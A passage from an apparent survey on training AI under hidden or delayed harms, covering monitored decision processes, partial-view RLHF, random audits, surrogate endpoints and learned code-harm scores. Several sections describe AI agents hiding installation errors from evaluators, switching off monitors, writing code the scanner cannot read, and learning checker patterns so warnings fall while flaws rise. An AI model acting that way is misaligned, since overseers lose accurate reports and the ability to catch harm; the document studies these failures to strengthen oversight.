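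The trainer also has to estimate the labelling rate, $c$. Fifty recorded flaws could mean a true rate of 1%, 2% or 10%, depending on whether $c$ is 50%, 25% or 5%, and the record fits all three equally well. One common shortcut is to average the model's predictions over the known harmful cases. This works if the file shows that some actions are certainly harmful, because such an action has a recorded harm with probability exactly $c$. But the file doesn't show with certainty which changes have hidden flaws. If the model could not tell flawed changes from safe ones at all, it would predict a 0.5% chance of a recorded flaw for every change. The trainer would then take 0.5% as the labelling rate, and the formula would give every change a 100% probability of being harmful.

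A better source is a set of harmful actions found using another method. If a thorough search finds 40 flaws and users had already reported 10 of them, the labelling rate is about 25%, provided the search is not biased towards the same easy flaws that users find.

### Monitored decision processes

The monitored Markov decision process is the reinforcement learning version of this problem. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent moving between situations and collecting rewards. In the monitored version, the environment produces a true reward at each step, and a monitor either reveals it to the agent or returns $\bot$, meaning "not observed". The agent's goal is to maximize the total true reward, including rewards it doesn't observe. The monitor can have its own states, such as on and off, and running it can carry a penalty.

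The usual way of exploring is to assume that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise, but this fails when some rewards are never observed. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) describe a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it presses a button, which loses it points. An optimistic agent assigns both coins a high value, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button and never gets the information that would correct its estimate.

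In the corridor the agent could learn every reward if it pressed the button. Problems of this kind are called solvable. In an unsolvable problem, some reward stays hidden whatever the agent does, and no amount of experience can establish the best policy. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, adopt a minimax rule for those. Take all the versions of the problem that the agent could never tell apart, which differ only in their hidden rewards. Choose the version $M_\downarrow$ in which every hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and find the best policy for that:

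$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}$$

where $V$ is the expected total of discounted rewards. In a solvable problem there is only one version, and the rule gives the ordinary best policy.

The difficulty for an algorithm is that it cannot know at the start which rewards are permanently hidden. If it assumes the worst too early, it avoids actions whose rewards it could have learned. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, the agent values an action whose reward it has seen $n$ times at its average observed reward plus a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, which encourages it to try unfamiliar things. An action whose reward it has never seen gets the lowest possible reward instead. (Both also get bonuses for uncertainty about the monitor and about where actions lead.)

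In "observe" episodes, the agent goes looking for unseen rewards. If it has tried something $n$ times without the monitor revealing the reward, it treats the chance of a revelation as being at most

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

with a separate constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 3$, the figure is 63% after three failures and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually gives up. The tested version made observe episodes steadily rarer as training went on.

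The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax best at all but roughly

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $H$ here is the longest episode. If the rarest visible reward goes from appearing one time in 4 to one time in 100, the bound grows 25-fold, and the researchers show that no algorithm can do essentially better on that factor. The bound is no forecast of training time, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ the term $(1-\gamma)^5$ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

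The algorithm beat the best earlier one on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five. It also found the minimax policy when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. But it keeps a count for every situation and action, so it can't handle tasks as large as writing software.

The theory also requires a truthful monitor, which either gives the real reward or reports that the reward is unobserved. Ordinary records of harm do not distinguish unchecked changes from safe ones, so a trainer who wants to use the minimax rule must first record which changes somebody has checked.

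### The cost of assuming the worst

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an agent that can take gold bars, meet a snake, or go through an exit whose outcome it can never see. The exit may lead to another snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold. The cautious agent always takes the gold, even if the exit leads to the treasure.

For the coding assistant, suppose a type of change is worth 5 points to the customer, 2% of such changes do 100 points of harm, and nobody can check them. On average a change is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points. The worst case is 5 − 100 = −95, so the minimax rule forbids all such changes, including the 98% that are harmless. A similar approach did badly with real borrowers in the Kreditech test, where labelling every refused applicant a defaulter, which is roughly what the rule prescribes, produced the worst model in the table. Refusals also harm applicants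 who would have repaid, and lenders never see that harm. If the rule assumes the worst about refusals as well as approvals, it may give no guidance.

Guessing hidden rewards from similar visible ones is less wasteful but can fail badly. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw its rewards only in the left half. A neural network learned to predict the rewards, and the robot watered plants properly on both sides, although the problem is unsolvable in theory. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering them carried a hidden penalty. The robot watered the cacti and the other plants at similar rates, even though it could tell them apart.

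Their remedy was to train 500 reward predictors from different random starting points, so that the predictors disagreed about unfamiliar plants. The robot then learned from repeated samples of ten predictors, using only the most pessimistic one or five in each sample. In one test, it encountered several kinds of plant whose rewards it had never observed. A robot with a single predictor watered one of these kinds about four times per episode. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, while watering familiar plants slightly more than before. This is much better than a blanket ban, but it works only where predictors disagree, and 500 predictors trained on the same incomplete records may all make the same mistake.

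### Evaluators who see part of what happened

In RLHF, a person rating an AI agent often sees a summary or a log instead of everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a policy learns from such ratings. Let $G$ be the true total reward for a piece of work, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the total that the evaluator expects after seeing the log. Standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise the average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

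The main example is an agent that installs software. It earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for graphics cards. It earns 10 more points if this works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so the agent loses 6 points for a hidden failure instead of 5.

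Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator judges it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. The evaluator therefore assigns this log an expected total of −2.

| | Errors shown | Errors suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Total if CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| True total if it fails | −4 | −5 |
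| Total the evaluator expects if it fails | −4 | −2 |
| True average | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Average the evaluator expects | 3.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator's suspicion alone does little to prevent this, because the policy that hides errors still scores higher until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more, on average, than the best policy does, so it looks better. As with the leak, this can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone.

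Too much suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification, in which the policy accepts a worse real result to correct an evaluator's underestimate. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best course is to install only the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with errors shown is worth −2.5 on average, and the evaluator also values it at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt CUDA, even though it will probably fail, because the visible error shows the evaluator that the agent hid nothing.

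If events fully determine what the evaluator sees, deceptive inflation and overjustification are provably the only two ways to go wrong. A policy that looks best but isn't must show one or both when compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it.

They propose modeling what the evaluator believes after seeing each log and using that to learn the reward. In four small tests, this led to the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those three results to luck. The exception was the example in the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. A learned reward could rate success with suppressed errors far too highly and still fit every choice the evaluator made, and more ratings of the same logs would not fix this.

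The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs. Small errors about those beliefs matter little when the ratings leave no such ambiguity, but people do not hold precise beliefs about everything an agent might have done in a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings of partial logs with some expensive ratings of the full record.

All of these tests used a simulated evaluator, and the CUDA example has only seven possible states. The researchers also cite 2024 experiments on language models by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had limited time. Those models are now old, so the experiments do not show how often current models behave this way. However, the theorem is about the ratings, so it would still apply to a more capable model.

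### Random audits

The methods so far make assumptions about unseen harms. A trainer can instead look for some of them by picking actions at random and examining each one thoroughly. If every action $i$ has a known probability $q_i$ of an audit, the estimated number of harmful actions is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{\text{audited } i} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the audit finds a harm. An action with a one-in-fifty chance of an audit stands for fifty like it.

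The weights let the trainer audit risky cases more often without distorting the estimated total. Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's 10,000 changes affect logins. The trainer audits half of those and 2% of the other 9,000, and finds 25 flaws among the login changes and 3 among the rest. Dividing each count by its audit rate gives an estimate of 25 / 0.5 + 3 / 0.02 = 50 + 150 = 200 flaws, or 2% of all changes. Without weights, the estimated rate would be 28 flaws in 680 audits, or 4.1%, about twice as high. The weighted estimate is noisy, however, because each of the three flaws outside the login changes counts as 50, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate by a quarter.

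Dividing each penalty by the audit probability also corrects the training signal. If the trainer audits 10% of upload pages, multiplies any penalty by ten and ignores ordinary reports, the average penalty is 10 points for the crash and 100 for the leak. The trainer now knows the detection probability, having set it. The correction works only if every action has some chance of being audited and the auditors can recognise the harm when they see it. Chen and colleagues, in their work on lending, call the first requirement the overlap condition.

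Rare harms make audits expensive. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a harm that occurs at rate $p$, the trainer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

audits.

| Goal, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one harm | About 30,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50% either way | About 154,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% either way | About 960,000 |
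| Reliably detect that a new version has halved the rate | About 470,000 of each version |

The flaws in the running example occur at a rate of 2%, so 149 audits would probably be enough to find one. At half an hour each, 30,000 audits would take one person more than seven years. If auditors miss half of the harms, the number of audits needed doubles.

Good targeting can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. If 1% of changes contain 90% of the rare harms, the rate among them is 0.9%, and about 330 audits should find at least one. The other 10% of the harms are spread across the remaining 99% of changes at a rate of about 1 in 100,000, so finding even one there takes about 300,000 audits. A trainer who skips those audits to save money is assuming that the rate there is low.

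Audits in other fields can harm the people involved. To learn whether the applicants it refuses would repay, a lender has to lend to some of them, and two-thirds of Kreditech's unscreened borrowers defaulted. Auditors can check a random sample of a chatbot's answers for false claims, but they won't know which readers acted on those claims.

### When the policy affects what people see

So far we have treated the detection probability as fixed for each kind of harm, but the policy can change it, just as it can change how long a flaw takes to surface. For example, a coding assistant might write in a programming language that the security scanner doesn't cover, or spread a change over many small edits that no reviewer reads together. Either would lower the expected penalty without reducing the harm.

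In the monitored problems, a policy readily learns to do without observation. In one of the tests by Kazemipour and colleagues, the agent loses 0.2 points for each step the monitor is on, and the best policy includes switching it off whenever it starts out on. This is correct under the rules of the problem, because the true reward counts whether or not anyone sees it, and an agent that has learned the task gains nothing from further monitoring. Overseers therefore stop getting evidence once the policy is confident, even if it is wrong.

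How the trainer handles missing rewards also affects whether a system seeks or avoids monitoring. Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the plant-watering robot ask for monitoring in exchange for a small deduction from its reward, and compared three ways of handling unseen rewards. When a network predicted the missing rewards, the robot soon stopped asking. When the trainer discarded unseen steps, it asked only while watering. When the trainer counted missing rewards as zero, it asked all the time, because good work earned no reward unless it was seen. With harms, the last result should reverse. A trainer that treats unreported harms as harmless counts unseen penalties as zero, so the system gets more reward by avoiding being seen.

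Audits are least vulnerable to this pressure when the policy has no influence over them. The trainer can draw the sample after the work is finished, at rates fixed in advance. The sample can include cases where the assistant declined to act or worked in places that people rarely check. Auditors should examine the work rather than the assistant's account of it.

Audits can also show whether a new version's flaws are harder to observe. Suppose a developer audits 5,000 changes from each of two versions at the same age and finds 100 flaws in each sample. Users had already reported 25 of the older version's flaws but only 10 of the newer one's. Reports have fallen by 60% while the flaw rate has stayed at 2%, so an overseer who relied on reports would wrongly conclude that the new version was much safer. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 changes, the same comparison would take about a million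 audits of each version.

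## Short-term measurements as stand-ins for long-term harm

An audit finds only the harms that exist that day, and measuring a rare one can take hundreds of thousands of audits. A trainer can instead measure something that shows up sooner, called a surrogate. A lender can count missed payments in the first three months instead of waiting years for defaults, and a developer can count a security checker's warnings instead of waiting for people to find flaws. The idea comes from medicine, where a cancer trial may have to run for years before researchers can tell from deaths which drug is better, but tumours shrink or grow within months.

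### Prentice's condition

Medical researchers in the 1980s often accepted a surrogate if it was well correlated with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard: a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. If $T$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, the condition is

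$$P(Y \mid S, T) = P(Y \mid S)$$

In words, once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment someone received does not improve your prediction of their outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so $P(Y \mid S)$ must differ from $P(Y)$. Prentice stated both requirements for rates over time, with $S$ as the surrogate's whole history up to each point in time.

One of Prentice's examples shows how hard this is to satisfy. Researchers wanted to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it die at the same rate whether or not they had screening. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. A security checker would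 have to meet a similar standard. Among the changes it flags, the share with a hidden flaw must be the same whichever version of the coding assistant wrote them, and the same must be true among the changes it doesn't flag.

A surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it probably wouldn't show the benefit of a drug that lowers cholesterol. Prentice thought it impractical to look for a surrogate that works for every treatment.

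### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with old data that include both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

$S$ now stands for all the short-term measurements, and $X$ for background facts recorded before the treatment. Researchers use a model fitted to old data to predict the long-term outcome from $S$ and $X$ in a new experiment, where nobody has seen that outcome yet. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average in the control group. The old data don't need to record who received which treatment.

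For the coding assistant, a developer might use two measurements from the first 30 days: whether the checker raised a warning, and whether somebody had to repair the change. The developer randomly gives projects the current version or a new one, and each version makes 10,000 changes. All the numbers here are invented:

| In the first 30 days | Flaw rate in old data | Share of current version's changes | Share of new version's changes |
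|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, no repair | 1% | 80% | 90% |
| Warning only | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Repair only | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Both | 10% | 6% | 3% |

For the current version, the index is

$$0.80 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 4\% + 0.04 \times 5\% + 0.06 \times 10\% = 2.0\%$$

and the same sum for the new version gives 1.5%. After a month, the developer predicts 150 flaws instead of 200. That answer depends on three assumptions:

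- Random assignment: chance alone decided which projects got which version, at least among projects with the same background facts.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds, given the background facts. A change with no warning and no repair is equally risky whichever version wrote it.
- Comparability: the same measurements imply the same risk in the new experiment as in the old data. A change with no warning and no repair has a 1% chance of a flaw in both.

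The developer controls how versions are assigned but can't check surrogacy from these data, because no record includes both the version and the eventual outcome. Comparability is especially doubtful for slow harms, because records old enough to include most of the flaws largely predate AI coding tools.

The method can work well when its assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job training experiment in California, using employment in the first six quarters as a stand-in for employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the actual nine-year outcome. Getting the same precision from the actual outcome would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that is unrelated to the treatment.

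*The Surrogate Index* uses the index to estimate an effect, but a trainer would want to use it to choose a policy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index this way for a company deciding which customers to target, and compared the resulting policy with policies trained on other measures. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that the index policy performed about as well as one trained on actual 18-month revenue, but they note that the test had little power to tell the two apart.

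The extra precision can also mislead. In the coding example, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted improvement runs from 0.44 to 0.56 percentage points if the old flaw rates are treated as exact. Even if the developer knew about every flaw, counting them directly would give a much wider interval, from about 0.14 to 0.86. The narrow interval covers only chance variation in the 30-day measurements, not the possibility that the surrogacy or comparability assumption is false.

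### The heart drugs that suppressed the symptom

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether doing so saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so the surrogate was known to respond in every one of them. The trial then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. It stopped early, after an average of ten months:

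| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In a trial of drugs meant to prevent irregular heartbeats, about 8.3% of the patients taking a drug died, compared with 3.5% of those taking the placebo, a difference that NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called highly significant. Irregular heartbeats caused most of the extra deaths. Anyone who judged the drugs only by how well they suppressed extra heartbeats would have recommended them.

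*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of later practice, argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's results to people with other heart conditions, who weren't in the trial. Prentice's warning applies here too, because a result for one set of patients and treatments may not hold for another.

### Three causes of the surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. It can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome directly, bypassing the surrogate. This seems the most likely explanation for CAST, although the investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. A lender could produce the same pattern by charging $200 a month in the first year of a loan and $600 a month afterwards. Missed payments in the first three months would fall, but defaults in the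 second year would probably rise.

Hidden confounding, where an unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome, can cause the paradox even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers watch more, and cancel less, when they have more free time. In old data, heavy viewing predicts loyalty partly because it reflects free time, which the service can't change. An index fitted to those data therefore exaggerates the benefit of getting people to watch more.

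Randomising the new experiment doesn't solve this. Two subscribers might each watch ten hours a week, one of them only because of a new feature. The one with the feature probably has less free time and is more likely to cancel. Even among people who watch the same amount, then, knowing who had the feature helps predict who will cancel, which violates Prentice's condition.

With enough confounding, the surrogate can point the wrong way. Suppose careful programming teams use a stricter checker, so they see more warnings, and also write safer code:

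| | Changes with a warning | Changes without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Careful teams | 20 flaws in 2,000 (1.0%) | 40 flaws in 8,000 (0.5%) |
| Careless teams | 8 flaws in 200 (4.0%) | 294 flaws in 9,800 (3.0%) |
| All teams | 28 flaws in 2,200 (1.3%) | 334 flaws in 17,800 (1.9%) |

A warning means more risk within each kind of team but appears to mean less risk when the teams' records are combined. An index fitted to the combined record would therefore favour an assistant whose code sets off more warnings. Recording which checker each team uses would fix the problem in this example, but a trainer can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded.

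The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects people differently. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that makes loyal subscribers watch much more and makes those close to cancelling watch slightly less. If 900 loyal subscribers each watch two more hours a week and 100 who are close to cancelling each watch half an hour less, average viewing rises by 1.75 hours a week. The loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, so if ten of the others cancel as a result, the service loses customers even though average viewing rose.

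### How often short tests mislead online platforms

Online platforms have more experience with surrogates than anyone else, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year and most last only weeks. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction between the short and long run, and suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. Microsoft researchers had looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

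Short-term measurements predict the direction of a long-term effect more reliably than its size. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users initially rose by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. On Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

The best-known supporting figure comes from 200 experiments at Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days. Across 1,098 test groups, the prediction and the actual 63-day result led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time.

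That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, and a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right in roughly that share of cases. The prediction identified 65% of the changes that the two-month data would have justified launching, and 21% of the changes it recommended would not have qualified on the full data. The test was also fairly easy, because the surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself and its 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day period. A developer who uses checker warnings to predict hidden flaws doesn't have this advantage, because the warnings measure something other than the flaws themselves.

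Zhang and colleagues found no case in which relying on the prediction would have meant launching a change that proved significantly bad after two months. They argue that missing some good changes is acceptable, because running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for them. Extra tests don't undo a harm that the prediction missed, so a trainer concerned with harm needs a higher standard than a company looking for improvements.

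The reversals that the workshop did identify were concentrated in a few areas: content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. Most of its examples concern the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook reduced quality filtering for a random group | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
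| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | More searching for each task | Users came back less often |

The most important Facebook filters targeted clickbait and pages built mainly to show adverts. A team that tested them for a month would have concluded that they reduced activity, and might have removed them. The evidence that this effect later reversed is weaker than the evidence for the early result. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) takes the one-month figure from an internal Facebook document, but it takes the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and doesn't give the size of that result.

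### Business outcomes are not harms

All these long-term outcomes are business measures, such as viewing, visits and revenue. Two weeks of viewing can predict two months of viewing, but that doesn't show that either predicts harm. If a chatbot convinces someone of a false medical claim and they keep coming back for more advice, the company records a success at both two weeks and two months.

Engagement can even rise with harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 post in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. They also cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to fail the company's quality scoring. The two-year result suggests that the company's long-term interests may overlap with those of its users, but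 nobody has shown how far.

Platforms have seldom been able to test surrogates directly against harms. Changes to a feed can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the effects on well-being or political polarisation are usually too small for a normal experiment to measure. User ratings reflect benefit more closely than clicks do, but they are also short-term measurements and need to be tested against harms in the same way.

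### Repairs and the data they need

Several newer methods each relax one of the index's assumptions but need data that many developers don't have. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden confounding with two indirect measurements of the hidden factor. In a job training study, that factor might be ability or motivation, which affects both early employment and later earnings.

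The method requires two measurements that reflect the hidden factor. The first must neither affect nor respond to the training or early employment, and must be available in both the old data and the new experiment. A test taken before the training is one example. The second is needed only in the old data, and must not help predict later earnings once early employment and the hidden factor are known. A survey of job-seekers' confidence might qualify. The method then fits a formula that predicts earnings from early employment and test scores, with errors that the survey answers cannot predict. If the answers still predicted the errors, the hidden factor would still be distorting the formula.

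This method came close to the experimental results on data from Job Corps, a US training programme, in cases where the ordinary index was biased. For code, the two measurements might be a security quiz that developers took before getting the assistant and a later survey about how carefully they reviewed its work. The old records would need to include both, and few developers collected such data years ago. The method still assumes that the treatment has no effect that bypasses the surrogates, so it would not have helped with CAST if the drugs killed people directly.

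Bibaut and colleagues avoid confounding by learning from many past experiments rather than ordinary records. Each experiment changed the short-term measurements at random, so comparing experiments shows how such changes affect the long-term outcome. A simple comparison is still biased, because if chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, both its short-term and long-term results look good even if the treatment did nothing. The researchers therefore split each group at random and compare the short-term results of one part with the long-term results of another, which received the same treatment but has unrelated chance errors.

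*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a later version that allows more complicated relationships between the short-term measurements and the outcome. Both versions can handle some direct effects, provided other short-term measurements track them closely enough. The main drawback is the number of long experiments required. Sigerson and colleagues say a developer needs at least as many of these as the index has measurements, and that few platforms have enough. For hidden flaws, an index with five measurements would need at least five randomised comparisons, each followed for years, and probably many more for a precise estimate.

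The ordinary index estimates the lasting effect of a temporary treatment, such as a training course, but a coding assistant stays in use after the test ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) handles continuing treatments by predicting the next period's measurements from the current ones, then repeating the step further into the future. In two experiments on WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts. The method requires repeated measurements of the same users, and assumes that each set of measurements captures everything about the earlier treatment that matters later.

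*PROXIMA* (2026) takes an existing surrogate, scores its reliability and looks for groups of users for whom it fails. That could reveal the problem with the wavering subscribers, if the data identify them as a group.

### A new system can break an old surrogate

Suppose the new coding assistant reduced its warnings by learning which patterns the checker recognises, as it might if the developer had used those warnings as a training penalty. Its changes with no warning and no repair now have a 2% chance of a flaw, not the 1% in the old data. The true rate is

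$$0.90 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 4\% + 0.02 \times 5\% + 0.03 \times 10\% = 2.4\%$$

The index predicted 150 flaws from the new version, fewer than the 200 the current version introduces, but the new version introduces 240. An overseer who sees only the index would approve the more dangerous version, with a narrow confidence interval to support the decision.

Checking the index against past releases would not reveal this, because it may have worked well for all of them. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tested a new surrogate on 123 past experiments that it chose because they resembled future ones. A developer with a new kind of AI system has no similar past cases to choose from. The workshop participants said that even an early reading of the outcome itself may perform poorly for new products and radical changes.

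They also described "metric gaming", in which a team changes the surrogate in a way that breaks its connection to the outcome. For example, activity on day 7 may have predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments. If a team then sends everybody a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up, but there isn't the same reason to expect people to stay.

Past experiments also provide less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones, because platforms usually stop a test when the early results are very bad. Platforms have to assume that the surrogate works equally well for both, but an overseer most needs it to work for harmful changes.

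Correcting the mistake using real outcomes would take a long time. After four years, people would have found about 126 of the current version's flaws and 152 of the new version's, a difference that could be due to chance. Detecting the difference reliably would require following about 34,000 changes from each version for four years. Auditing about 21,000 changes from each could give the answer sooner.

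When auditors can't recognise the harm, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". The developer has to set aside a holdout group before release, because once every project has switched, none remain to serve as a comparison group.

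## Learned harm scores as training penalties

Surrogates measure what happens after an action, such as a missed payment or a repair, so even a fast one usually takes days or weeks. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt almost immediately, so the score has to come from the action itself. When the action is writing code, a program or a model reads or runs the code and estimates how harmful it is, and the trainer uses that estimate as a penalty.

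### From old vulnerabilities to a penalty

To build a learned scorer, a developer collects examples that people, tools or other models have marked as harmful or harmless, and trains a model to predict the marks. The policy then trains to

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda\,h(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward for doing the task, $h$ the harm score, and $\lambda$ the weight of the harm penalty. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

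The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Suppose a change earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses $\lambda h$ points, where $h$ is the estimated probability of a hidden flaw. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a passing change with a harm score of 90% still earns 0.55 points, so the assistant gains by writing it. With $\lambda = 2$, it earns −0.8, but so does a safe change that the scorer wrongly rates at 90%. An empty file earns 0, so the assistant may learn to write nothing wherever false alarms are common.

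Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a scorer on public collections of past vulnerabilities, which typically pair the code before a security fix with the code after it. They had GPT-4.1 write an explanation for each label, trained the scorer, a small open model, to reproduce the explanations and labels, and then rewarded it for correct verdicts. They also tell the scorer which type of weakness to look for, because they designed each training task to elicit one type from the assistant. Across four test sets, the scorer caught 81% of the vulnerable snippets, and 59% of the snippets it flagged were vulnerable. GPT-4.1 caught 76%, with the same share of correct flags.

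Such collections label only the flaws that somebody found and fixed. If the repaired version has a second, unnoticed flaw, that version is still labeled as safe code, and the scorer learns the false negative label.

### What each kind of detector catches

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on CWEval, a set of 119 coding tasks with tests for both function and security. The last two columns below apply the detectors' rates to the coding assistant's 10,000 changes, of which 200 contain a flaw.

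| Detector | Flawed cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Flaws caught out of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 34% | 18% | 67 | 1,759 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72% | 50% | 144 | 4,942 |
| GPT-5.2 reading a record of the code running | 99.8% | 24% | 200 | 2,344 |
| FALCON, using rules only | 97% | 2.3% | 195 | 228 |
| FALCON, using rules and GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 200 | 268 |

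Because flaws are rare, even the best detector would raise more false alarms than real ones. The last three rows also overstate how well their detectors perform, because for those rows Le and colleagues ran the code on CWEval's own test inputs. The rates therefore measure how well a detector recognises a working attack, but not how often it would have found one.

Static analysers apply fixed rules and need no paid model. Wu and colleagues argue that they suit reinforcement learning badly because they cover a limited list of weaknesses, run slowly, and often need a complete program when the assistant has written only one function. Model judges can read any fragment, but they have to infer what the code would do. Having GPT-5.2 judge the code by reading it also cost about 14 times as much in model fees as running FALCON's full verifier with the same model.

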